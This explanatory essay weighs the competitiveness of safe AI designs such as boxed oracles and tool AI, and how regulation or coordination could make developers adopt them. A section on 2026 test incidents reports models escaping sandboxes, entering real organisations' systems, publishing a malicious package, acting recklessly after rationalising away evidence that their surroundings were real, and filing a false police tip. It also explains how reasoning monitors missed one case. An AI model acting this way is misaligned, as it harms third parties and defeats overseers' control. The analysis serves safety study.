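# Adopting uncompetitive safe AI designs through regulation or coordination

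## What makes a safe AI design uncompetitive

A safe AI design is uncompetitive if it lowers an AI system's risks but sacrifices so much usefulness, money or time that a developer who adopts it alone expects to lose to rivals who do not. The loss is measured against the unrestricted design, which is the most capable and profitable system the same developer could build without the safety restriction. A company may believe that the restricted system is safer and still decline to build it, because its customers can go elsewhere. An argument for such a design therefore has to address both whether the restriction reduces risk and what would lead developers to accept the loss.

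Oracles, AI with mathematical safety guarantees and tool AI are three well-known designs of this kind.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an oracle as an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions, so any effect it has passes through the person who asked. Developers would pair it with boxing, which isolates the system except for narrow, chosen channels to the outside. For example, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an oracle that can only pick from a limited list of permitted answers.

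*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) discusses AI with mathematical safety guarantees under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Such a system comes with a proof that its risk is below a set threshold. Engineers get this proof through formal verification, in which they write a precise specification of what the system must do and avoid, then prove that the system meets it in a form a computer can check.

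Tool AI is AI that people direct at each important step. Its unrestricted counterpart, an agent, plans and carries out many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one.

Each restriction takes away something customers would pay for. An oracle can recommend a flight but cannot book it, and a tool has to wait for its user. The proofs have a more basic problem, since nobody can yet produce them for the most advanced systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes such methods as neither common nor practical for frontier AI.

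### The alignment tax

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers call the sacrifice this requires the alignment tax, or safety tax. Here the term covers any performance, money or time a developer gives up by building the safer version of a system. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in an online forum's reference pages, describes the two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum, alignment destroys all performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no AI at all.

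Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three forms in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the extra researcher time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

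Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computation a model needs at run time to recover the lost performance. If the aligned model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better result, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 130 units where the unaligned model uses 100, so the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gets 40 percent by counting the first attempt as extra.) The measure works only where more computation can recover the performance. For an oracle or a tool it often cannot; for example, a system that may only answer questions can't send an email, however much computation it uses.

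For the other two forms, Leike gave figures from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. He roughly guessed that its development cost was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's, and most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for later models, once OpenAI had the infrastructure and could reuse its data. Leike did not expect this time saving to last, since more capable models will need different techniques.

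An alignment tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original had not been trained to help them. This kind of alignment doesn't need a law to require it. Safeguards that stop customers from doing what they want, however, can make a product less competitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and these competitors were more widely adopted, though Leike warned that the products also differed in other ways.

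*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) makes a related distinction between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Evan Hubinger wrote it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could build the system without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Leike's development and delay taxes affect training competitiveness, while the performance tax affects performance competitiveness. An oracle may easily be training competitive, since it can be trained in much the same way as any other language model, and still not do enough of what people want to be performance competitive.

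How uncompetitive a safe design is depends on its use. Hubinger considered this for "microscope AI", in which people train a model only to predict data, then study its internal workings and use what they learn to make their own decisions. Such a system could compete where a few high-quality decisions matter, as in running a company or doing AI research, because one human in the loop adds little cost. It would not help with large numbers of small decisions, each worth too little to justify hiring a person.

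### Reducing the tax and paying it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished two responses to the tax. Technical work can reduce it by making safe methods cheaper or more capable, or developers and governments can be willing to pay it. In a comment on Christiano's talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah interpreted much of AI policy as an attempt to improve the ability to pay it.

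Most technical researchers prefer to reduce the safety tax. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to shrink it by improving the performance of safe designs, and to measure what remains. Results on current models are fairly encouraging. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. The survey also covers methods that reduce such losses but don't quite eliminate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a wider set of studies and finds no reason to assume that a loss is unavoidable. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic text to a model's training data and saw only a marginal effect on its capabilities. They expect developers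 to be more willing to adopt techniques when the tax is this low.

All of this evidence concerns changes to the training of ordinary models. It has little bearing on designs that forbid a whole class of actions, where the loss of capability is the safety measure itself. Better engineering can make an oracle's answers more useful, but a system that could act would no longer be an oracle. For such designs, much of the tax will remain, and somebody has to bear it. Developers do not always adopt even safety measures that demand little of them. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them.

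### How large a tax is too large

Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. Christiano was more hopeful in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He thought society had a good chance of coping with a 10 percent difference in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but was pretty unlikely to cope with a tenfold one. The two views are compatible because Leike was describing a market with no common rule, while Christiano was counting on some coordination.

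Christiano worries about large productivity gaps because their effects compound. Owners of more productive systems earn more, reinvest more and grow faster, so even a small amount of unsafe investment can come to dominate. Christiano estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the owners' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. Christiano also expected the penalty for human involvement to rise as AI becomes cheaper relative to human labour. If so, tool AI's disadvantage grows over time, and a rule that developers tolerate today may become hard to maintain.

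An AI system that does not have to succeed in the market can bear a much higher alignment tax. Leike pointed out that if using AI systems to align each new generation of AI took 1 percent of that generation's development cost, a tax of 1,000 percent on this work would bring it only to 11 percent. A restricted system might also be useful as a component, for example as a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by an agent. People disagree about how much capability they need from safe AI. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities.

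The judgement that the three designs are too uncompetitive for voluntary adoption thus rests mostly on expert argument. No survey seems to have asked specialists how much competitiveness a developer would lose with each design. The closest, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), had 53 experts rate areas of technical research, from a list of 105, by how far success would reduce severe harm and how much progress 10 million dollars would buy, but did not cover competitiveness. Figures are also scarce, though the research organisation RAND has estimated the economic growth at stake if AI stays a tool. AI Impacts' page *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* consists of one sentence, which states that AI systems with preferences of their own are likely to be commercially desirable in many cases. The 2024 review of companies' safety publications found only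 two papers on safety by design, which is at most a hint about how competitive such designs are.

### Two developers and one choice

A small example shows why a developer might refuse a design that it would like everyone to use. All its figures are invented. Two developers each choose, at the same time, between a restricted and an unrestricted system. If both restrict, each earns 70. If neither does, each earns 100. If they differ, the unrestricted developer earns 150 and the restricted one 20, because most customers leave. Each unrestricted system also costs each developer 30 in expected harm, that is, the damage from an accident multiplied by its probability. The net results are these:

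| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A 70, B 70 | A −10, B 120 |
| A does not restrict | A 120, B −10 | A 40, B 40 |

Take developer A. If B restricts, A gets 70 by restricting too and 120 by not doing so. If B does not restrict, A gets −10 by restricting and 40 otherwise. Either way A is 50 better off without the restriction, and B reasons alike, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 70. The trouble is that A's gain of 50 costs B 80, in lost sales and added risk, and nothing in A's accounts records that. David Krueger made the general point in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023): safety is expensive and also a common good, so developers have too little incentive to invest in it. (Formal race models replace these fixed payoffs with chances of winning that depend on how much safety each side gives up.)

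If each developer must pay a fine of more than 50 for an unrestricted system, restricting becomes the better choice whatever the other does, and both receive 70. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 200 to have the same effect, so the chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine.

Suppose the tax is heavier: customers care much less for restricted systems, and two restricted developers earn only 30 each. Without any restriction they still earn 40 each, so they no longer gain from an agreement and would have reason to lobby against one. The public might still gain, because the table leaves out harm to everyone else. If that harm from two unrestricted systems exceeds their benefit to customers by more than 20, society as a whole is better off without them. But enforcing the restriction now takes a larger penalty. A developer whose rival restricts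 earns 30 by restricting too and 120 by not restricting, so only a penalty above 90 makes both restrict. With a penalty of 60, one would restrict and the other would pay the penalty and take the market.

### Mandate, industry standard, leading developer

Christiano's essay lists coordination among researchers, international restrictions on unsafe AI, and a safety-conscious project with a large enough lead. Together with national law, these correspond to three ways an uncompetitive design could come into use.

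A mandate is a legal duty to use a design, or a legal ban on its less safe alternative. It supplies the penalty in the example and can work even when the developers don't want it. Its weakness is that it may not cover developers in other countries. If B is abroad and faces no penalty, the law moves A from 40 to −10 and gives B 120, so some mandates would need agreements between states. Christiano thought that action by the most efficient jurisdictions could suffice if unsafe systems were only modestly better, and he would have been surprised if international politics held back systems many times more efficient.

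An industry standard is a common rule that developers adopt themselves. In the first version of the example, signing one is worth 30 to each developer. Each would then gain 50 by quietly breaking it, so the standard needs its own enforcement, such as by customers or insurers who insist on compliance. In the second version, developers have no reason to sign. Christiano expected informal pressure to make up for small gaps in efficiency but was unsure about large ones. Such pressure could come, for instance, from engineers who prefer to work on projects they consider beneficial.

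The third route relies on a developer whose lead (the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival) lets it bear the tax alone. The example assumed two developers who release at the same time. A developer with no rival on the market can spend months on extra safety work, or sell a weaker product, without losing customers to an unrestricted system until a rival arrives. On Christiano's account, the developer would have to keep its lead indefinitely, or at least until someone finds a design that is both safe and efficient.

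## Boxed systems that only answer questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed the oracle proposal in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They allowed for an oracle far more intelligent than its users.

Operators can restrict an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, in several ways. They can box the hardware so that, for instance, answers come out only as text on a screen. They can limit the kinds of questions they ask, reset the system between questions, and compare its answers with those of other oracles. Designers can also try to shape the system's goals so that it has no reason to pursue anything beyond a correct answer.

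"Thinking Inside the Box" found it hard to control even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Isolation doesn't stop people from reading the answers and acting on them, which is the purpose of having an oracle. If an oracle scores better when its readers react in a certain way, it has an incentive to choose answers for their effect on those readers. A question also leaves out much of what the person asking cares about, so a correct answer can still lead to harm.

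In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs to deal with manipulative answers. They assumed that the box works perfectly, but that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would get its highest possible reward by getting free. A design that is safe under such pessimistic assumptions about the oracle should also be safe for weaker systems.

### The counterfactual oracle

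A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose an investor asks what a company's share price will be in three months. The oracle gives a number, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Usually the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and the investor then reads the number. Occasionally, say once in a hundred questions, the number stays permanently hidden from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close its number was.

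Let F be the share price and o the oracle's answer, and let I be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when o is the expected value of F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, an answer of 50 has an expected score of −100, while an answer of 40 or 60 has −200. The score counts only in erasures, so the best answer is the expected price given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by influencing the investor, because the investor only reads answers that earn no reward. This design requires an automated scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate.

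The design puts no limit on the length of an answer, and users can ask many questions in one batch. But they lose the erased answers, so with an erasure rate of one percent, someone who asks 1,000 separate questions gets about 990 answers. Nobody may ask a second oracle the other ten questions, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, since the oracle gets feedback only from erasures. At this rate it needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scores, and each score for the share price takes three months to arrive.

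Every question also needs an outcome that the automated system can measure. Doctors who ask whether a treatment will work must be ready to test it if the oracle's answer is erased. Otherwise, the oracle has no incentive to answer well. Requests for an essay or legal advice have no obvious outcome to measure.

Even a correct answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, and reading it can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction stayed hidden, the company earned its original profit, between 0 and 25. When the prediction became public, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the company earned 70 percent of its original profit plus 60 percent of the predicted one. If both the original and predicted profits were 6, for example, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 =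 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. This toy experiment confirms the mathematics but can't show how an advanced system would behave.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

With a low-bandwidth oracle, people do read the answers that earn rewards, but the oracle can only choose from a list of answers they have judged harmless. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no". If the question is which of ten shares will do best next week, the list is the ten names. People read the oracle's choice and can act on it. At the end of the week, the oracle gets a reward of 1 if its share did best and 0 if it did worst, with equal steps in between. The reward must depend only on that answer, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

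The length of the list limits how much information an answer can convey. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice among 1,024 answers carries at most 10. A working program of 200 lines with 40 characters each takes up 64,000 bits, at 8 bits per character. Even if compression reduced this to 10,000 bits, the program would hold a thousand times as much information as the choice among 1,024 answers.

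Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case where people are confident in the safety of messages only up to 5 bits long, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. This is safe if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they run the second. If people can judge the halves only together, the two oracles could combine permitted answers into a message that nobody has approved. This method doesn't suit programs well, because 5 bits is less than one character, which is too little of a program for anyone to judge.

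People can ask a low-bandwidth oracle questions that no automated system could score, such as which research project on a list to fund. They can fund the project it picks and, for comparison, one chosen at random, then reward the oracle by how much better they judge its choice to have been. Unlike users of a counterfactual oracle, they have to avoid questions where the answer can make itself true. For example, if the oracle names a share that will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price.

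### Would anyone settle for an oracle?

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy gave a reason to doubt it in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for controlling highly capable AI. Their argument applies even to an oracle that is perfectly safe. Its owners could achieve more by turning it into a system that acts by itself, and so could their rivals. Trading algorithms, for example, make decisions within fractions of a second, so a firm that had a person approve every trade would lose to firms that did not. Armed forces have a similar reason to let people supervise robotic weapons instead of approving each action. (The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would also be more intelligent than systems that only give advice.)

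In the earlier example of two developers, the safety of A's oracle doesn't reduce what B can earn with an agent. The argument therefore requires only that oracles be less profitable than agents in enough markets, not that they be useless.

An oracle can be valuable even if it gives only short answers. If exactly one of 1,024 candidate drugs works, finding it by testing them in random order takes about 512 trials on average. A correct 10-bit answer identifying the drug reduces this to one. Like Hubinger's microscope AI, an oracle could be competitive where a few good decisions matter most.

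Developers might also be able to build and use oracles before anyone knows how to make a powerful agent safe, because neither of the 2017 designs requires the AI to share human values. A developer could ask an oracle which of several safety methods will do best in a planned test, then use the answer when building an agent.

This is a good case for building oracles, but it doesn't answer Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection. A drug company could buy an oracle's advice while a trading firm buys an agent, and the agent would be as dangerous as before. Oracles reduce the overall risk if they replace agents, which would probably require a rule against agents, or if their answers help make later agents safer. The second route doesn't require a ban, but there must be enough time to ask the questions and use the answers before someone builds a dangerous agent.

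### What developers did

ChatGPT resembled an oracle when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It answered in text from what it had learned in training and could not browse the web. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let it search the web, run code and use other companies' services. Other developers made similar changes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a report on simulated misbehaviour by AI agents that most people still used AI only through chat, but that AI systems were increasingly making decisions and acting for users, with tools such as coding environments and email clients.

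The early chatbots had neither of the protections Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed. Their answers could run to hundreds of words, and developers trained them partly on ratings by people who had read the answers, feedback that a counterfactual oracle never gets. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how safe a carefully designed oracle would be. It does support the prediction that developers would not stop at systems that only answer questions, although it doesn't show how much business a developer would have lost by stopping there.

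### Test systems that reached the internet

Developers still use boxing when they test models. A cybersecurity test normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model tries to break into simulated targets. The model is still an agent, but its actions are supposed to stay inside the sandbox. In 2026, several of these tests affected real organisations.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but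 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

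Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty set-up, since the models seemed to believe that everything they found was simulated. It revised this view in September, after re-running Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI's case is less reassuring, because its models escaped an isolated environment.

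The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its cybersecurity test to the internet. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

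Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder cases, some of them on US government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

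### A boxing rule for tests or for products

No law required Anthropic to accept this restriction, and it didn't wait for its rivals to do so. One reason is that boxing a test loses no customers, so the alignment tax is mainly delay and less realistic results. The delays were noticeable but short. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a pause in external cybersecurity tests, a shorter one in internal tests, and several weeks without some of the riskier training environments.

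The loss of realism may matter more. A test without internet access reveals less about how a model will behave on live websites, where customers will use it. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

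OpenAI's response relied more on monitoring. Fortune (2026) described tools that should alert OpenAI's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. This monitoring keeps tests more realistic, but a model with internet access can do harm in half an hour. A common rule for tests would have to specify which of these approaches is enough.

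A boxing rule would be much harder to introduce for products. Anthropic's isolation requirements do not apply to customers who use models with safeguards, and a company that disconnected its products would lose the customers who want agents. Anthropic justifies the difference by pointing out that cybersecurity testers use models with reduced safeguards. It found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, but there is no obvious reason why a cyberattack filter would stop a model from sending a false tip to the police.

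A product rule would also have to cover customers. An oracle can answer a question with a list of commands, and a customer can write a short program that runs them and sends the results back as the next question. Together, the oracle and the program are an agent, even though the developer sold only answers. A regulator would have to either monitor how thousands of businesses use the product or limit the answers so strictly that they couldn't contain usable commands. Lawmakers could instead favour passive oracles without banning agents, and a proposed law discussed later takes that approach.

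Tests take place in fewer organisations, and Anthropic's requirements for its testing partners give an inspector a fairly concrete list of things to check:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Testers have looked for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and have confirmed that the model can complete its task without leaving the permitted area.
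- The prompt states which targets and actions the model may use. It gives boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and makes no claims about the environment that could turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model breaks the rules, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

An inspector could confirm much of this by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox and by comparing network logs with the list of permitted connections. Network logs are probably better evidence than a model's account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

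Making sure that the inspector sees every test is harder. Anthropic overlooked relevant transcripts in its first search, and the two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. An inspector who waited for complaints could therefore miss serious violations. Developers would have to keep a complete record of their test runs and give outsiders access to it. Anthropic has agreed to something similar with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. But the arrangement is voluntary and lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

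## What the economy gives up if AI stays a tool

Tools can do more than oracles because they can also edit files and operate other software under a person's direction. If a law allowed only tools, companies could still use AI in most jobs but could not hand a whole job over to it. The economy would lose whatever it could have achieved with agents beyond what people would achieve with tools.

### Waiting for a person

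Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expected the economic difference between tool and agent AIs to be large. Agents do not have to wait for people, and Gwern argued that they also become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from.

The point about waiting follows from Amdahl's law, a principle from computing. Each further speedup of one part of a process saves less time, because the other parts make up more of the total. Suppose a person spends nine hours researching and writing a market report and one hour checking it. If an AI does the research and writing nine times faster and a person still checks the result, the report takes two hours. Even if the AI took no time, the check would still take an hour, so the process can't become more than ten times faster.

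The pressure to drop the human check also grows as the AI improves. If the check takes an hour, it is a tenth of the total time when the AI's part takes nine hours, but half when the AI's part takes only one. A company that skips the check can then finish each report in half the time. This supports Christiano's expectation that the penalty for human involvement will rise.

Having a person check an AI's work may be worth the delay if the person catches mistakes, but Gwern doubted that this would last. In advanced chess, people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click, increasingly decided games.

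Chess is unusually well suited to removing people because its rules define exactly what counts as a win. An architect's client rarely states everything that matters, so a person who can correct the AI's work may stay useful for longer. Gwern accepted that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to use them to remain.

### Choosing what to learn from

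The claim about intelligence is less obvious. Suppose a laboratory wants to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the material has melted at a single temperature. Finding the melting point to within about a degree takes roughly 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random. A system that chooses the temperatures itself can always test the middle of the remaining range. Each test then halves the range, so ten tests are enough (2^10 is 1,024). Real problems are rarely this simple, and some of the gains that Gwern cites for well-chosen experiments are closer to 50 percent.

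AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a more realistic example. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Playing against itself then raised it from professional level to well above any human, because it could try positions that never occurred in those games.

Gwern also argues that an agent can always choose only to answer, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and better when actions help. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act.

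The argument is convincing about training but less so about use. Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include a system's decisions about which part of a picture to examine and how long to keep computing. A tool can make these decisions without affecting anything outside the computer. A developer could also train a Go program by self-play and then sell it as a tool that suggests moves. A law that restricted only how people use AI would therefore preserve much of the advantage. The main loss would be what a system could learn by acting in the real world, for example by running its own laboratory experiments.

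### Where the intelligence comes from

In the discussion of the essay *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak told Gwern that he thought most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, which involves no actions. On this view, the predictive model behind an early chatbot such as GPT-3.5 is like a forklift, because it supplies most of the power. Developers had spent 99.9 percent of the computation on this model, then used a little further training to turn it into a useful chatbot. Different further training could turn the same model into an agent that trades shares.

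Barak's reason was that training a large model can take trillions of small adjustments, which seemed impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. At one second per action, 3.6 trillion actions in a row would take more than 100,000 years.

This is weaker evidence now than it was in 2023, because developers have since put much more computation into training models in simulated environments, where many copies can practise at once. The 99.9 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to newer models, even if they still get most of their general knowledge from prediction.

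Barak accepted that AI systems would drive cars, write code and execute trades, and did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits as agents. The two writers therefore disagree much less about how much the economy would lose under a tool-only law than about where intelligence comes from. If Barak is right, such a law would sacrifice little intelligence but be easy to evade, because anyone with access to a good predictive model could add the layer that makes it an agent.

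### Two imaginary economies

Neither writer estimated how much output a tool-only law would cost. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In the tool economy, AI only helps people. In the agent economy, AI systems do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. Both economies start with the same output, population, capital and technology.

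Yearly output in the tool economy is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

where K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. The agent economy has an extra term:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Here N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. If there are as many agents as human workers and each replaces one worker, H + ωN is twice H. Output then rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57 percent, even before companies buy more machines.

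Technology improves through research, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In the tool economy, research effort is (1 + t) × R, where R is the number of human researchers and t is the boost they get from AI, between 0.1 and 0.9. With 1,000 researchers and a boost of 0.5, effort equals that of 1,500 people. In the agent economy, research effort is R + aM, where M is the number of agents that do research and a is the number of human researchers each agent is worth, between 1 and 20. (One passage of the RAND report gives the upper limit of a as 10.) If 10,000 agents worth three researchers each join the 1,000 people, effort equals that of 31,000 people.

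The tool economy cannot catch up by hiring, because its number of researchers grows by only about 60 percent by 2045. The supply of agents depends instead on computing hardware. Companies spend between 0.3 and 10 percent of the economy's output on hardware, and its price falls by 15 percent a year, so a dollar in 2045 buys about 26 times as much as in 2025. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents that each unit of hardware can run also rises as hardware gets cheaper. This is Sytsma's simplified way of representing agents that build or improve other agents.

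Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma simulated both economies 1,000 times, each time with a different combination of values chosen to cover every range evenly.

### Growth to 2045

The simulations produced these averages, with an economy without AI for comparison:

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
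| Without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The agent economy grows faster than the tool economy by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 its output is on average about 3.6 times as large. This average depends heavily on a few extreme simulations, in which agents multiply so fast that output becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger. A single simulation with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average. At the median growth rates of 4.6 percent with agents and 2.0 percent with tools, the agent economy would be only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. A society that chooses tools would still give up a huge amount of output.

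In about 2 percent of the simulations, the tool economy grows faster, though only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to inefficient agents and too little computing power. Another possible reason, based on the research formulas, is that human researchers in the agent economy don't get the boost from tools, so they may achieve less than researchers in the tool economy if agents are scarce.

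To find out which assumptions mattered most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from each simulation's inputs, then shuffled the values of one input at a time to see how much the predictions depended on it. The conversion rate from hardware to agents mattered most. The share of output that companies invest in computing and each agent's research productivity were also important.

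The conversion rate, the most important input, is also one of the most uncertain, ranging from one agent per 100 units of hardware to one per 100,000. Sytsma cites an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. An agent that needed this much computation during normal working hours would use only about a quarter of a unit. Even the most efficient agents in the simulations need about 400 times as much. If real agents came closer to the brain's efficiency, there would be far more of them and the gap would probably be larger.

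The results also depend heavily on whether agents make new ideas easier or harder to find. Sytsma represents this effect with a number between −0.03 and 0.03 and calls the range "pure speculation". Changing the number by 0.01 can shift the growth gap by one to three percentage points.

Most of the gain from agents comes late and requires them to take over research almost completely. Growth hardly improves when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they make up more than 90 percent, the agent economy grows over 30 percentage points faster than the tool economy by 2045. In most simulations the agent economy starts to pull ahead of the tool economy within 10 to 15 years, so a tool-only law that lasted five years would give up much less growth than a permanent one.

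Keeping AI a tool would still delay the gains from agents. Sytsma estimates that getting agents that can replicate themselves one year earlier would be worth about 60 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP). But this calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. By the same method, an economy growing 2 percent a year without agents would gain about 20 percent of GDP from being moved forward a year. Subtracting this gain puts the cost of delaying agents by a year closer to 40 percent of GDP, if the other assumptions hold.

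### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculated how valuable the safety of the tool economy would have to be to make up for the lost output. The result depends on how willing a society is to take risks, because a cautious society gives less weight to the few simulations in which output grows explosively. The safety benefits would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP for a society with little aversion to risk, and 1.2 times for a very cautious one.

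These totals cover all 20 years. They are fairly low because the two economies diverge late and Sytsma discounts future output by 8 percent a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for 21 cents today. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the benefits would have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

Suppose agents brought a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and a tool-only law removed it. The law would break even if preventing a catastrophe that was otherwise sure to happen were worth 120 to 280 years of GDP. If the risk were 10 percent, 12 to 28 years would be enough. Most people would value human survival more highly than this, and Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest. But if the worst agents could cause were a deep recession that cost one year of GDP, even a 10 percent risk would not come close to justifying the law.

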